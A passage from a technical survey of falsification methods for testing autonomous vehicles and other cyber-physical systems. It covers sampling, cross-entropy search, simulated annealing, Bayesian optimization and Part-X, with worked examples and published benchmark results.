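| 200 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 14 | 16 |
| 400 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 35 | 33 |

Halton sampling leads by only one or two collisions in each of the first three rows, and random sampling leads in the last, so the results are weak evidence for Majumdar and colleagues' view that Halton sampling reveals more failures, especially in short searches. It is more telling that the Halton share stayed at about 8% throughout, while the random share rose from 6% to almost 9%. If 8% of the feature space fails, about 8% of the sampled points will fail under either method, but the count will be steadier when the points are evenly spread.

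So a tester who wants many failures gains little from even spreading, and a driving study with a larger budget suggests the same. In *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied how the surrounding cars drive, including their preferred speed, following distance and how considerately they change lanes. A scenario counted as critical if the test car came too close to a collision or had to brake too hard. A simple distance rule, rather than a neural network, controlled the test car.

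One study compared plain random draws and randomized evenly spread points with its own adaptive method, which ran 200 new scenarios per round. The method pushes new points away from old ones, but less strongly from those that proved critical, so the search concentrates near known critical scenarios. The evenly spread points covered the space extremely well but, like the random draws, found critical scenarios slowly. The adaptive method found many more but covered the space somewhat less well.

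### Covering parameters and covering behaviours

A tester who finds few or no failures will want to report how thoroughly the search covered the feature space. Discrepancy and dispersion both measure this. A simpler method is to divide each parameter's range into intervals and calculate the share of the resulting grid cells that contain at least one simulation, but this is practical only with few parameters.

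For categories, such as the colour of a car, testers often count k-way combinations. A set of tests has full 3-way coverage if, for any three parameters, every combination of their values occurs in some test. This takes far fewer simulations than testing every combination of all the parameters. Ten parameters with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but 80 random tests achieve full 3-way coverage with a probability of at least 95%, according to a formula from Majumdar and colleagues.

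These measures all describe the inputs, and different inputs can produce the same behaviour. In another of Majumdar and colleagues' tests, a car had to follow the one in front through fog of varying density. In 15 of the 49 runs in denser fog, it moved less than 5 metres. Any coverage measure counts those runs as 15 separate points, but a developer would probably see one problem. Conversely, a small change in the input can change the behaviour. A network trained to follow a red car also slowed down for oncoming cars that were red, yellow or green, but not blue.

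Some researchers therefore measure what happens during the drive. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) start from a catalogue of 95 types of traffic conflict from a large study of human drivers. They train a model to recognise these types in a car's internal sensor data, which shows which ones the car has rarely encountered. But a vision-language model generated the training labels, so the model learns their mistakes too. Because the catalogue is based on human driving, it is also unlikely to have an entry for a car that brakes at certain colours.

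### Confidence intervals for evenly spread points

After 1,500 independent random runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability p is about 0.2%. This bound doesn't apply to 1,500 Halton points, because they aren't independent draws. The points are fixed, so repeating the search either hits a given failure region every time or misses it every time. The dispersion guarantee still applies, but only to regions that contain a large enough box.

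If the points are randomly scrambled, each one on its own is equally likely to land anywhere, so the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of p. The points within one scrambled set still depend on one another, so the usual error formula doesn't apply. Owen recommends running several independently scrambled copies, perhaps five or ten, and calculating the error from how much their results differ. With R copies, the estimated variance of the overall average is the sum of the squared deviations of their results from that average, divided by R(R − 1).

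Suppose five copies of 100 simulations find 8, 9, 8, 7 and 8 failures. The average is 8%, and the formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for 500 independent draws with the same average. With only five copies, the error estimate is rough, so the interval should be wider than the usual two standard errors.

The method gives no usable error estimate when no copy finds a failure, because the results are then identical and the calculated error is zero. The copies can still be treated as independent trials, but if ten copies of 150 simulations each find no failures, they show with 95% confidence only that a new copy would find one less than 26% of the time. A tester who expects to find no failures and needs a bound on p does better with independent random draws.

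## How do cross-entropy search and simulated annealing learn from earlier simulations?

Random and Halton sampling ignore the results of earlier simulations when choosing the next setting, whereas cross-entropy search and simulated annealing use the robustness of earlier runs. Cross-entropy search keeps a probability distribution over the feature space and shifts it towards settings with low robustness. Simulated annealing keeps a single current setting and moves from it to another, preferably one with lower robustness.

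### From estimating rare events to finding them

The cross-entropy method grew out of attempts to estimate the probabilities of rare events, as *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) explains. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations these estimates need, by an amount that depends on the distribution from which the tester draws. The ideal distribution would produce only failures, in proportion to their realistic probabilities. Every weighted result would then equal the failure probability p, so one simulation would give the exact answer. But the tester can't write down this distribution without already knowing p and which settings fail.

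Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe the method as an adaptive form of importance sampling that approaches the ideal distribution in steps. The tester chooses a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and looks for the member f closest to the ideal distribution g. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(g(x)/f(x)) over draws x from g. Since g is the same for all candidates, the closest one has the highest average of ln f(x) over the failures. The tester can therefore find it from a sample of failures without a formula for g.

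When failures are rare, the first batch of simulations may not contain any. Cross-entropy search therefore starts with an easier target, the worst-scoring runs in the batch, whether or not they violate the specification.

### Draw, select, refit

For falsification, the general algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of settings from the current distribution and simulate them.
2. Sort the runs by robustness and keep the lowest-scoring fraction, often a tenth. These are the elite runs.
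3. Refit the distribution by choosing the parameters v that make the elite settings x₁, x₂, … most probable: v_new = argmax over v of Σ ln f(xₖ; v).
4. Draw the next batch from the refitted distribution, and stop at a counterexample or when the budget runs out.

To estimate a probability, the tester also has to weight each term of the sum, as in importance sampling. A tester who only wants to find a counterexample can leave these weights out.

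The refit is usually a simple calculation. For a bell curve, the new mean and standard deviation are those of the elite settings. Suppose a search draws 30 cruising speeds from a bell curve with mean 15 and standard deviation 3, and the three elite runs, those with the lowest robustness, have speeds of 17, 18 and 19. The refitted curve has mean 18 and standard deviation 0.8, whether or not any of the 30 runs ended in failure.

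Three similar draws can narrow the curve so much that later batches almost all fall near them. ESIEE's lecture notes *Stochastic optimization* therefore smooth the update. The new mean is α times the refitted mean plus (1 − α) times the old one, and the standard deviation is updated the same way. With α = 0.7, the next batch is drawn from a curve with mean 17.1 and standard deviation 1.5.

Learning from harmless runs can save many simulations. Suppose a failure requires three parameters to lie in the top tenth of their ranges, so p = 0.001, and robustness falls steadily as the lowest of the three rises. If each refit captured exactly the worst tenth of the previous distribution, the failure probability would rise tenfold per round, from 0.001 to 0.01 to 0.1. With 100 simulations per round, the search would almost certainly find a counterexample within 300 simulations, whereas uniform random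 sampling would have a 26% chance of finding one in the same number. A real refit would be less exact because it has to work from only ten elite settings per round.

Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012) applied the method to temporal logic in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*. Hybrid systems combine continuous change with sudden switches, as when a car accelerates and changes gear. The paper presents several families of input distributions, and the choice of family limits what the search can learn.

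### VerifAI's buckets

VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler splits each parameter's range into equal buckets and shifts probability between them. VerifAI's documentation refers to the source code for the details of the update, but the smoothing formula illustrates the principle. The refitted distribution gives each bucket a probability equal to the share of the selected runs that fell into it. If the sampler updates after each counterexample, that share is 1 for the counterexample's bucket and 0 for the others.

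Take cruising speed, with five buckets and α = 0.1. Each counterexample then shrinks all five probabilities by a tenth and adds 0.1 to its own bucket. Here are two updates, after counterexamples at speeds of 17 and 19:

| Speed | Start | After a failure at 17 | After a failure at 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
| 12–14 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
| 14–16 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
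| 16–18 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.252 |
| 18–20 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.262 |

The top bucket ends up slightly ahead because the effect of the earlier counterexample has begun to fade. If 20 counterexamples in a row came from one bucket, its probability would reach 90%, and each of the others would have 2.4%.

Each counterexample raises its bucket's probability, which makes the next one more likely to come from the same bucket. Suppose two buckets fail equally often and together hold almost all the probability. The chance that the next counterexample comes from either bucket equals that bucket's current probability, so on average neither gains. But random gains and losses accumulate until one bucket has nearly all the probability. This takes a few hundred counterexamples with α = 0.1 and only about ten with α = 0.5. VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* cites sensitivity to the results of initial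 samples as the reason for adding the multi-armed bandit sampler, which also revisits neglected buckets.

### Before the first counterexample

A bucket sampler can learn from harmless runs only if they trigger updates. If it updates only on scores below zero, its probabilities stay uniform until the first counterexample, even when earlier runs were near misses. Finding that counterexample therefore takes as long, on average, as with random sampling. Such a sampler would help a tester collect many counterexamples, but not find out sooner whether any exist.

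With a threshold above zero, the sampler would also learn from near misses. In the cone scene, it could update whenever the car came within a metre of violating the minimum distance. But if the threshold were too high, almost every run would trigger an update, and the bucket probabilities would reflect how often each bucket had been sampled rather than how dangerous it was.

The monitor also has to produce graded scores. In an example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage*, the monitor checks only whether a network's prediction is correct, which amounts to a score of 1 or 0, so no run can count as a near miss. The falsifier records a violation when the score is below 0.5. A sampler that updated only on scores below zero would not learn from these failures, because they score 0. The example sets the 0.5 cut-off separately from any sampler-specific parameters, so a tester has to check both.

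In a test by Viswanadha and colleagues, a car approached a four-way intersection along with other cars and had to stay at least 5 metres from each of five of them. When only a run that violated all five distances counted as a failure, the cross-entropy sampler found no counterexample. The bandit sampler, which received the five distances as separate requirements, found violations of between three and five of them, depending on their priorities and on whether simulations ran in parallel. The cross-entropy sampler may have had nothing to learn from until a run violated all five distances, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because both the sampler and the scoring changed.

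### When two parameters have to match

If each parameter has its own distribution, ten parameters with five buckets each need only 50 probabilities, whereas a joint distribution over all combinations would need almost ten million. Separate distributions are enough if a failure simply requires high speed and a slow reaction, since the sampler can learn each of these on its own.

Cross-entropy search can fail to improve when it fits a separate distribution to each variable. Suppose two cars approach an intersection, each equally likely to arrive in any of five time slots, and they collide whenever they arrive in the same slot. Five of the 25 combinations are collisions, so the failure probability p is 0.2. Among the collisions, each car still arrives equally often in all five slots. Refitting to a large, representative set of collisions therefore gives each car the same uniform distribution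 as before, and the next batch fails no more often than the last. A joint distribution could put all its probability on the five matching pairs, making every draw a collision.

In practice, chance determines which slot the sampler favors. With the update rule from the table, one collision in the fourth slot raises that slot's probability to 0.28 for both cars, and the failure rate rises from 20% to 20.8%. After 20 consecutive collisions in that slot, the rate would be about 82%. The sampler then finds many counterexamples, but nearly all of them come from one of the five slots where the cars can collide.

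Sampling each parameter from a separate distribution can also make the search test harmless settings. If failures occurred only when one of two parameters was low and the other was high, each distribution would favor low and high values equally. Half of the draws would then pair low with low or high with high, which causes no failures.

### Accepting a worse scenario

Simulated annealing takes its name from the slow cooling of hot metal, which lets the atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. In falsification, robustness plays the part of energy. The search starts from some setting, proposes another and simulates it. If the robustness of the proposal is the same or lower, the search moves there. If it is higher by an amount Δ, the search still moves there with probability

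exp(−Δ/T),

where T is the temperature. These uphill moves allow the search to leave a local minimum, a setting from which every small change raises the robustness although much worse settings exist elsewhere.

Suppose the current scene leaves a margin of 1.0 metre and the proposed one 1.4 metres, so Δ = 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, the search accepts the proposal with probability exp(−0.8), or 45%. At 0.1, the probability is exp(−4), less than 2%. A cooling schedule gradually lowers the temperature, so the search explores widely at first and later makes almost only downhill moves. If the temperature drops by 5% after each simulation, it falls from 0.5 to below 0.1 in 32 steps.

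Simulated annealing can use the difference between two harmless runs from the second simulation onwards, whereas a bucket sampler that updates only on counterexamples has to find one first. However, each annealing step needs the result of the previous one, so a single walk can't use five simulators at once. Cross-entropy search can run a whole batch of simulations in parallel.

### Annealing-style search in S-TaLiRo

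*Monte Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties* (Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2010) introduced a random walk guided by robustness. In experiments on conventional control systems, it found violations more consistently than uniform sampling. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) extended this work with S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox. According to *Stochastic Local Search*, S-TaLiRo has since offered both simulated annealing and cross-entropy. PSY-TaLiRo, a related tool for Python, also includes an annealing method.

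In one example, Abbas and colleagues tested a model of an automatic transmission in runs of 30 simulated seconds. They described the throttle by seven control points, each a value between 0 and 100 that applied for part of the run. The specification required the car to stay below 120 km/h throughout or the engine to stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute throughout, so a counterexample had to break both limits in the same run. The search needed 41 simulations to find a counterexample.

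The proposals matter as much as the acceptance rule. Choosing the next setting uniformly from the whole feature space has little advantage over random sampling, as Abbas and colleagues note, because it makes no use of the current position. Drawing from a bell curve around the current setting does use it, but many proposals may fall outside the allowed ranges. S-TaLiRo's walk uses a hit-and-run scheme instead:

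1. Pick a random direction.
2. Work out how far the line through the current setting runs in that direction, and in the opposite one, before it leaves the feature space.
3. Pick a point on this line segment, usually closer to the current setting than to the ends.

For example, a search that scales cruising speed and reaction time to run from 0 to 1 might start from (0.7, 0.5). In the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can move forward by at most 0.5 before the speed reaches its upper limit, and back by at most 0.625 before the reaction time reaches its lower limit. A forward step of 0.25 leads to (0.85, 0.7). In the original units, the speed rises from 17 to 18.5 and the reaction time from 0.85 to 0.91.

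Without scaling, the feature space would be 10 units long in speed and only 0.3 in reaction time. Most random directions would reach the limits on reaction time after a tiny change in speed. Abbas and colleagues warn that hit-and-run can stop producing useful new proposals in a space stretched like this, and recommend transforming the space first.

Their program also monitors how many proposals it accepts and adjusts the temperature to keep acceptances and rejections about equal, rather than following a fixed cooling schedule. If the walk gets stuck in a local minimum and the program rejects nearly every proposal, it raises the temperature again. It can also adjust the typical step length, since shorter steps change the robustness less and so are accepted more often.

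A search that finds no counterexample still returns the simulated run with the lowest robustness. Abbas and colleagues point out that this can be useful even when engineers have formally proved the system correct, because the run may reveal a smaller safety margin than they intended.

### What the convergence proofs promise

Uniform random sampling will eventually hit any failure region with positive volume. A proof that a guided search will also eventually find a failure is therefore no reason to prefer it, unless the proof also establishes how long the search takes.

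Abbas and colleagues prove that, in a walk at a fixed temperature, the share of time spent at each setting approaches a value proportional to exp(−ρ/T). At T = 0.5, a setting with a robustness of −0.5 would receive about 20 times as many visits as one with a robustness of 1. The proof assumes a finite number of settings, which always holds on a computer. But the number of steps needed to get close to these shares grows with the number of settings, and they call it invariably large. The transmission example has 10^14 settings even with 100 possible values for each of the seven control points.

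The classical guarantee that simulated annealing reaches the lowest robustness holds only if the temperature falls very slowly. At step k, the temperature must be at least c/ln(k + 1), where c is the largest rise in robustness that the walk may have to climb to escape a local minimum. If c is 2 metres, the temperature may reach 0.5 after about 54 steps, but 0.2 only after 22,000 and 0.1 after 485 million, so the guarantee does not cover the schedule that reaches 0.1 in 32 steps.

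Theorists have shown that when cross-entropy search covers finitely many settings with a constant α, its distribution settles on a single setting. The probability that this setting is the best one approaches 1 as α gets smaller, but a smaller α also slows learning.

With a larger α, the search can miss a failure permanently. Suppose a failure needs one particular bucket out of five for each of three parameters, so the chance of drawing it is initially 0.008. The search draws batches of 50 and updates with α = 0.1, and the elite runs of every batch lie in other buckets for all three parameters, near a harmless local minimum. Each round multiplies the chance of drawing the failure by 0.9³, or 0.73. Even over unlimited rounds, the search would draw the failing combination only about 1.5 times on average, with a 23% chance of never drawing it. A tester can prevent a permanent miss by drawing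 a fixed share of each batch uniformly, but with a share of one in ten, those draws would produce this failure only once every 1,250 simulations on average.

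## How does Bayesian optimization choose the next simulation?

Bayesian optimization uses every past run to choose the next simulation, whereas simulated annealing compares each new run only with the current one, and cross-entropy search summarizes past runs as a probability distribution. After each simulation, Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the robustness of settings that haven't been simulated yet, and uses those predictions to pick the next setting. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives an error bar for each prediction.

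### A prediction with an error bar

A Gaussian process assumes that similar settings have similar robustness. Its kernel is a formula that turns the distance between two settings into a degree of similarity. A common choice is the bell-shaped kernel

k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

Here τ is the standard deviation of robustness before any simulation, and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which robustness changes noticeably. With several parameters, each has its own length scale and the exponential factors multiply. A parameter with a very long length scale has almost no effect on the prediction.

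Suppose n simulations have produced a list of scores y. Let K be the n-by-n table of kernel values between the simulated settings, k(x) the list of kernel values between a new setting x and each simulated one, and μ the average robustness expected before testing. The predicted robustness m and its variance s² are then

m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ)

s²(x) = τ² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

The prediction is μ plus a weighted sum of the differences between past scores and μ. The standard deviation s is close to zero near a setting that has already been simulated and rises towards τ far from all such settings. If the simulator gives different scores for the same setting, the tester adds the noise variance σ² to the diagonal of K. Programs usually estimate quantities such as μ and τ from the runs themselves, choosing the values that make the observed scores most probable.

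An acquisition rule turns m and s into a choice. Expected improvement asks by how much, on average, a run at x would undercut the lowest score so far, f*, counting a run that doesn't undercut it as zero:

EI(x) = (f* − m(x)) Φ(z) + s(x) φ(z), with z = (f* − m(x)) / s(x).

Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. The search simulates the setting with the highest expected improvement. The simpler confidence-bound rule instead chooses the setting with the lowest m(x) − κs(x), which is κ standard deviations below the prediction. Both rules favour settings with a low prediction or a large uncertainty.

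### One step from three simulated speeds

In the cone scene, the cruising speed ranges from 10 to 20. Suppose all other parameters are fixed, and runs at speeds of 12, 15 and 18 had margins of 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0 metres. Suppose also that μ = 2, τ = 1 and ℓ = 2, and that the simulator has no noise. The kernel value is then 0.88 for speeds one unit apart, 0.61 for two units and 0.32 for three.

For a speed of 17, the formula gives the three runs weights of −0.091, 0.390 and 0.757. Their scores differ from μ by 1.0, −0.5 and −1.0, so the prediction is 2 − 0.091 − 0.195 − 0.757 = 0.957. The standard deviation is 0.32. The same calculation for other speeds, with κ = 2 for the confidence bound, gives:

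| Speed | Predicted robustness | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.71 | 0.78 | 0.004 | 1.15 |
| 13 | 2.65 | 0.32 | 0.000 | 2.02 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.071 | 0.51 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.149 | 0.33 |
| 19 | 1.20 | 0.44 | 0.092 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 0.78 | 0.127 | −0.07 |

Among whole-number speeds, expected improvement picks 17, next to the speed with the lowest score so far. The confidence-bound rule picks 20, where the predicted score is worse but the uncertainty is more than twice as large as at 17. With κ = 1, it would also pick 17.

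Suppose the search simulates a speed of 20 and the margin is 0.4 metres. The prediction for a speed of 19 then falls from 1.20 to 0.63, and its standard deviation falls from 0.44 to 0.16. The search recalculates the whole table and chooses again. Evaluating these formulas takes far less time than running a simulation, so the search can compare thousands of candidate settings before choosing the next one to simulate.

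### What the regret bounds promise

The regret of a run is the difference between its robustness and the lowest robustness anywhere in the feature space. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, adapt a known bound for the confidence-bound rule to falsification. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret over N runs is at most

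√(C β N γ).

C depends only on the noise, √β is the factor κ that the rule must use, and γ is the most information that N runs could provide about the function. Both β and γ grow with N. If their product grows more slowly than N, the average regret per run shrinks towards zero. The best run is at least as good as the average one, so its value approaches the minimum.

Once N reaches Cβγ/ε², the best run's score is within ε of the minimum, with the same confidence. If that score is still above ε, the tester can conclude that no setting in the feature space violates the specification. When random sampling finds no failures, it can only put an upper limit on the failure probability p. The conclusion from Bayesian optimization is much stronger, but it also requires much stronger assumptions.

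The main one is that robustness is smooth in the sense defined by the kernel. The proof requires a known limit B on how strongly the function may vary, and B enters the formula for the factor directly:

κ = B + 4σ √(1 + ln(1/δ) + I),

where I is the information gained so far. With B = 2, noise of σ = 0.1, 95% confidence and I = 5, κ is about 3.2. Coming within 0.1 of the minimum would then take almost 9,000 simulations even if γ stayed at 5. For the bell-shaped kernel, γ grows at most in proportion to (ln N)^(d+1), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and 1,000 runs, that expression exceeds a billion, so the bound is of no practical use there.

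A tester rarely knows B, and the kernel may also be wrong. In the worked example, the model predicts a robustness of 2.38 at a speed of 13.5, almost seven standard deviations above zero. If there were a narrow band of failures around 13.5, nothing in the model would direct the search there. The error bars are reliable only if the length scale is right, and three runs provide little information about it.

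### Kinks and jumps in robustness

Robustness often isn't smooth, because temporal logic defines it using minimums and maximums. Suppose the car must keep its distance from the cones and also not overshoot the lane, and each margin changes smoothly with speed. The overall robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so its curve has a kink at the speed where the other margin becomes the smaller one.

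A bell-shaped kernel describes curves without kinks. If the curve being fitted has a kink, the fit can round it off, even though the lowest score may lie there. A shorter length scale follows the kink more closely, but each run then provides information about a smaller neighbourhood, so the search needs more runs.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the larger of sin w + 0.65 and cos w + 0.65, for w between 0 and 10. This function drops below zero only in a narrow valley around a kink, and the valley covers about 1.6% of the range. They ran 15 searches of 50 steps each, starting from five random points. With a single Gaussian process for the whole function, the search took more than 35 steps to settle on the minimum, and in five of the 15 searches it never did. With one process for the sine and another for the cosine, it took about five steps every time.

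Robustness can also change sharply between two almost identical settings, for example when a small change in reaction time decides whether the car swerves in front of the cones or behind them. Splitting the specification into parts doesn't help, because the jump comes from the car's behaviour.

### A separate model for each part of the specification

Deshmukh, Horvat and colleagues applied Bayesian optimization to control signals in 2017. According to *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024), they handled signals described by many numbers with random embedding, which searches a space with fewer dimensions. Ghosh and colleagues object that this approach ignores the specification's structure and so violates the smoothness assumption, which makes the search slow or causes it to miss counterexamples.

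Their own method fits a Gaussian process to each basic condition, then combines the resulting lower bounds according to the "and" and "or" in the specification. Suppose that at some setting the predicted margin is 1.0 for condition A, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 1.5 for condition B, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With κ = 2, the lower bounds are 0.6 and 0.3. The specification's lower bound is the smaller value, 0.3, if it requires both conditions, and the larger, 0.6, if either is enough. The search next simulates the setting with the lowest combined bound. Each simulation gives the scores of all conditions, so the extra models need no extra runs.

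Ghosh and colleagues tested this on trained controllers in two simulated tasks, with 200 runs per search and ten searches per method. In the first task, a robot arm had to reach a target or at least avoid unnecessary rotation, and the search varied six parameters. Separate models consistently found more counterexamples than a single model, and random sampling found none in some searches. The lowest robustness averaged −0.128 with separate models and −0.121 with one, so the worst failures found with separate models were only slightly more severe.

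The difference was larger in the second task, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The specification combined three conditions with "and" and "or". With one of the two controllers tested, the average lowest robustness was −0.54 for separate models, −0.39 for a single model and −0.04 for random sampling. Yet the single model found fewer counterexamples than random sampling. A badly fitted surrogate can thus keep the search in harmless settings, and a tester can't detect this from a low failure count alone.

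Modelling each condition separately removes only the kinks caused by "and" and "or". A condition such as "always at least 5 metres away" can still have a kink on its own, because "always" also takes a minimum, over time, and the closest moment can switch from early to late in the run as a parameter changes.

### Sampling by the probability of failure

Expected improvement and the confidence-bound rule are designed to find the lowest robustness, but falsification needs only a negative value. Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore estimate where the failing region lies. At each step they spread candidate settings evenly over the space, calculate each one's probability of having negative robustness, and draw the next setting in proportion to these probabilities. In the worked example, the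 probability is 2.8% at a speed of 20 and 0.1% at 17, so 20 would be about 23 times as likely to be drawn.

Another method also models the parts of the specification separately, but combines probabilities instead of bounds. If one part holds with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, both hold with probability 0.72, so the probability of a violation is 0.28. Multiplying them assumes that the two models' errors are independent. In a constructed example, one part never scored below 1 and the other had two narrow dips. A single model needed an average of 55 evaluations to find a failure (standard deviation 45), while separate models needed 17 (standard deviation 8).

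Silvetti and colleagues then tested the method on the automatic transmission, with 50 searches per requirement. For time-varying inputs such as the throttle, the search starts with a constant signal and adds control points one at a time, choosing when each takes effect as well as its value. The table shows the average number of simulations until the first counterexample, alongside a confidence-bound search and the best of three methods in S-TaLiRo:

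| Requirement, with speed and engine-speed limits | Probability of failure | Confidence bound | Best S-TaLiRo method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits hold throughout (160; 4,500) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Low engine speed implies low speed (75; 4,500) | 3.2 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Low engine speed implies low speed (75; 4,000) | 8.5 | 13.6 | 43.1 |
| High speed implies low engine speed (80; 4,500) | 5.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
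| High speed implies low engine speed (90; 4,500) | 7.7 | 10.5 | 11.0 |

The third row shows a real advantage for the new method. The other rows are weaker evidence because nearly all their searches end within a dozen runs, and in the first and last rows the best S-TaLiRo method was uniform random sampling. Running fewer simulations didn't always save time. In the third row, the new method took 9.1 seconds and S-TaLiRo took 4.9, because the transmission model runs quickly while the Gaussian processes are slow.

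The approach can also restrict the search to cases where a conditional requirement applies. One requirement was that the car stay at or below a speed of 100 whenever the engine turned at 3,000 revolutions per minute or less. No input could violate it, but a run at higher engine speed satisfies it trivially, without testing it. With the confidence-bound rule, 43% of the sampled inputs met the engine-speed condition. Silvetti and colleagues raised the share to 87% by first using the model to select inputs likely to meet it.

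### Searching several requirements at once

Each simulation can be scored against all of a tester's requirements, so a tester with ten requirements could run one search instead of ten. Conjunctive Bayesian optimization, or conBO, joins the requirements with "and" and searches for a simulation that violates at least one of them. Khandait and colleagues describe ConBO-LS, the large-scale version that took part in ARCH-COMP.

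This method models how the requirements depend on each other, whereas the basic model of Ghosh and colleagues treats them as unrelated, though they note that it could include correlations. In a transmission, for example, full throttle raises both car speed and engine speed, so how close a run comes to one limit helps predict how close it comes to the other.

ConBO-LS also concentrates on a subset of requirements that seem most likely to be violated. When it finds a counterexample to one requirement, it removes that requirement and continues with the rest. For the transmission's ten requirements, it starts with 100 sampled points and then chooses settings one at a time, up to 1,500 simulations in total. Ten separate searches with the same limit could use 15,000. With only one requirement, the method becomes ordinary Bayesian optimization.

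The shared simulation budget complicates comparisons. If ConBO-LS finds a counterexample to the last requirement on simulation 1,000, it ran many of the earlier simulations for other requirements, whereas a competing method's count includes only simulations for one requirement.

### Splitting the feature space with Part-X

Because Part-X models each region of the feature space separately, it can cope with jumps. It assumes only that robustness is smooth within each of a number of regions, whose borders it doesn't know in advance. Pedrielli and colleagues describe a cycle:

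1. In each undecided region, gather enough spread-out points to fit a Gaussian process, then add more by expected improvement.
2. Estimate the lowest and highest plausible robustness in the region from the model's error bars.
3. If even the lowest plausible value is above zero, classify the region as satisfying the specification. If even the highest is below zero, classify it as violating.
4. Cut each region that remains undecided along a randomly chosen parameter and repeat.

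Part-X keeps running some simulations in regions it has already classified, with more in those where the model predicts a higher chance of failure, and reopens a region if the new results contradict its label. It stops when it has used its simulation budget or classified every region except those too small to divide. In the competition, it used 20 initial points and 20 expected-improvement points per region, cut regions in half, and had a limit of 2,000 simulations.

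Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on the volume that Part-X misclassifies, but the proof takes the kernel's settings as known and the initial models as adequate. The competition provides a rough check on the estimated failing volume, since the average wait of a random search is 1/p. Khandait and colleagues report both this average and Part-X's 95% interval, for inputs in a format prescribed by the competition:

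| Transmission requirement | Average wait, random | Implied failing share | Part-X interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a shift into second gear, stay there for 2.5 seconds | 74 | about 1.3% | 0% to 0% |
| If the engine stays below 3,000, keep the speed below 35 for 4 seconds | 157 | about 0.6% | 5.8% to 19.4% |

The averages for random search come from only ten searches, but such a small sample can't explain gaps this large. For the gear requirement, Part-X found counterexamples in all ten attempts but still estimated the failing volume as zero. One possible reason is that the published algorithm adds up only the regions it has classified as violating, so counterexamples scattered through undecided regions may not count. In the other case, the models apparently predicted failures well beyond the settings that actually fail.

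Part-X can also analyse runs from another search without adding any of its own. It splits the space into regions and classifies them from the existing data, so users can compare how much failing volume different tools have uncovered.

### Why the model becomes expensive

A Gaussian process makes predictions by solving equations involving the n-by-n table K, and the work grows with the cube of n. Going from 100 runs to 1,500 multiplies the work by 3,375. An ordinary computer can still solve the equations for 1,500 runs quickly, but the program has to solve them again for each new length scale it tries, and it refits the model after every simulation.

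A few seconds of calculation are negligible if a simulation takes a minute, but if it takes a hundredth of a second, random sampling could complete hundreds of runs in the time it takes to choose one with the Gaussian process. Pedrielli and colleagues therefore recommend Bayesian optimization when simulations are slow. In the competition, simulations accounted for between 39% and 96% of Part-X's total running time, depending on the benchmark.

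Splitting the runs among local models reduces computation. Ten models with 150 runs each together need about a hundredth of the computation of one model with 1,500 runs. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022) also tried local models, confined to trust regions that grow and shrink during the search. They also tried a variant that starts from an expert's guess about where failures lie.

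### Mixing cheap and costly simulators

A tester may have both a detailed simulator and a rougher, faster one. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization uses the fast one to find out where to spend runs on the detailed one. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, link the two with the equation

ρ_high(x) = η ρ_low(x) + gap(x).

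The number η scales the simpler simulator's robustness, and a second Gaussian process models the remaining difference from the detailed simulator's robustness. The search then chooses a setting and a simulator together. For each pair, it calculates how much a run would reduce the uncertainty about where the lowest robustness lies, and divides this by the computation the run needs. If the detailed simulator needs five times as much computation, the search picks it only when a run there would reduce the uncertainty by more than five times as much as any run in the simpler one.

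In 2022, Shahrooei and colleagues tested trained controllers on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. They made the less accurate simulator by adding sensor noise to the detailed one or rounding its values to two decimal places. The method cut the number of detailed runs by 20%, 24% and 23% in the three tasks with sensor noise, and 10%, 12% and 20% with rounding.

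These savings are partly hypothetical because the researchers assumed that a detailed run takes five times as long as a less detailed one. Adding noise to a simulator or rounding its output doesn't make it five times faster. Even at that ratio, replacing 24% of the detailed runs with faster ones saves only 19% of the running time. In the landing task, using the detailed simulator alone also found worse violations, with the lowest robustness averaging −0.55, compared with −0.36 and −0.49 for the mixed searches.

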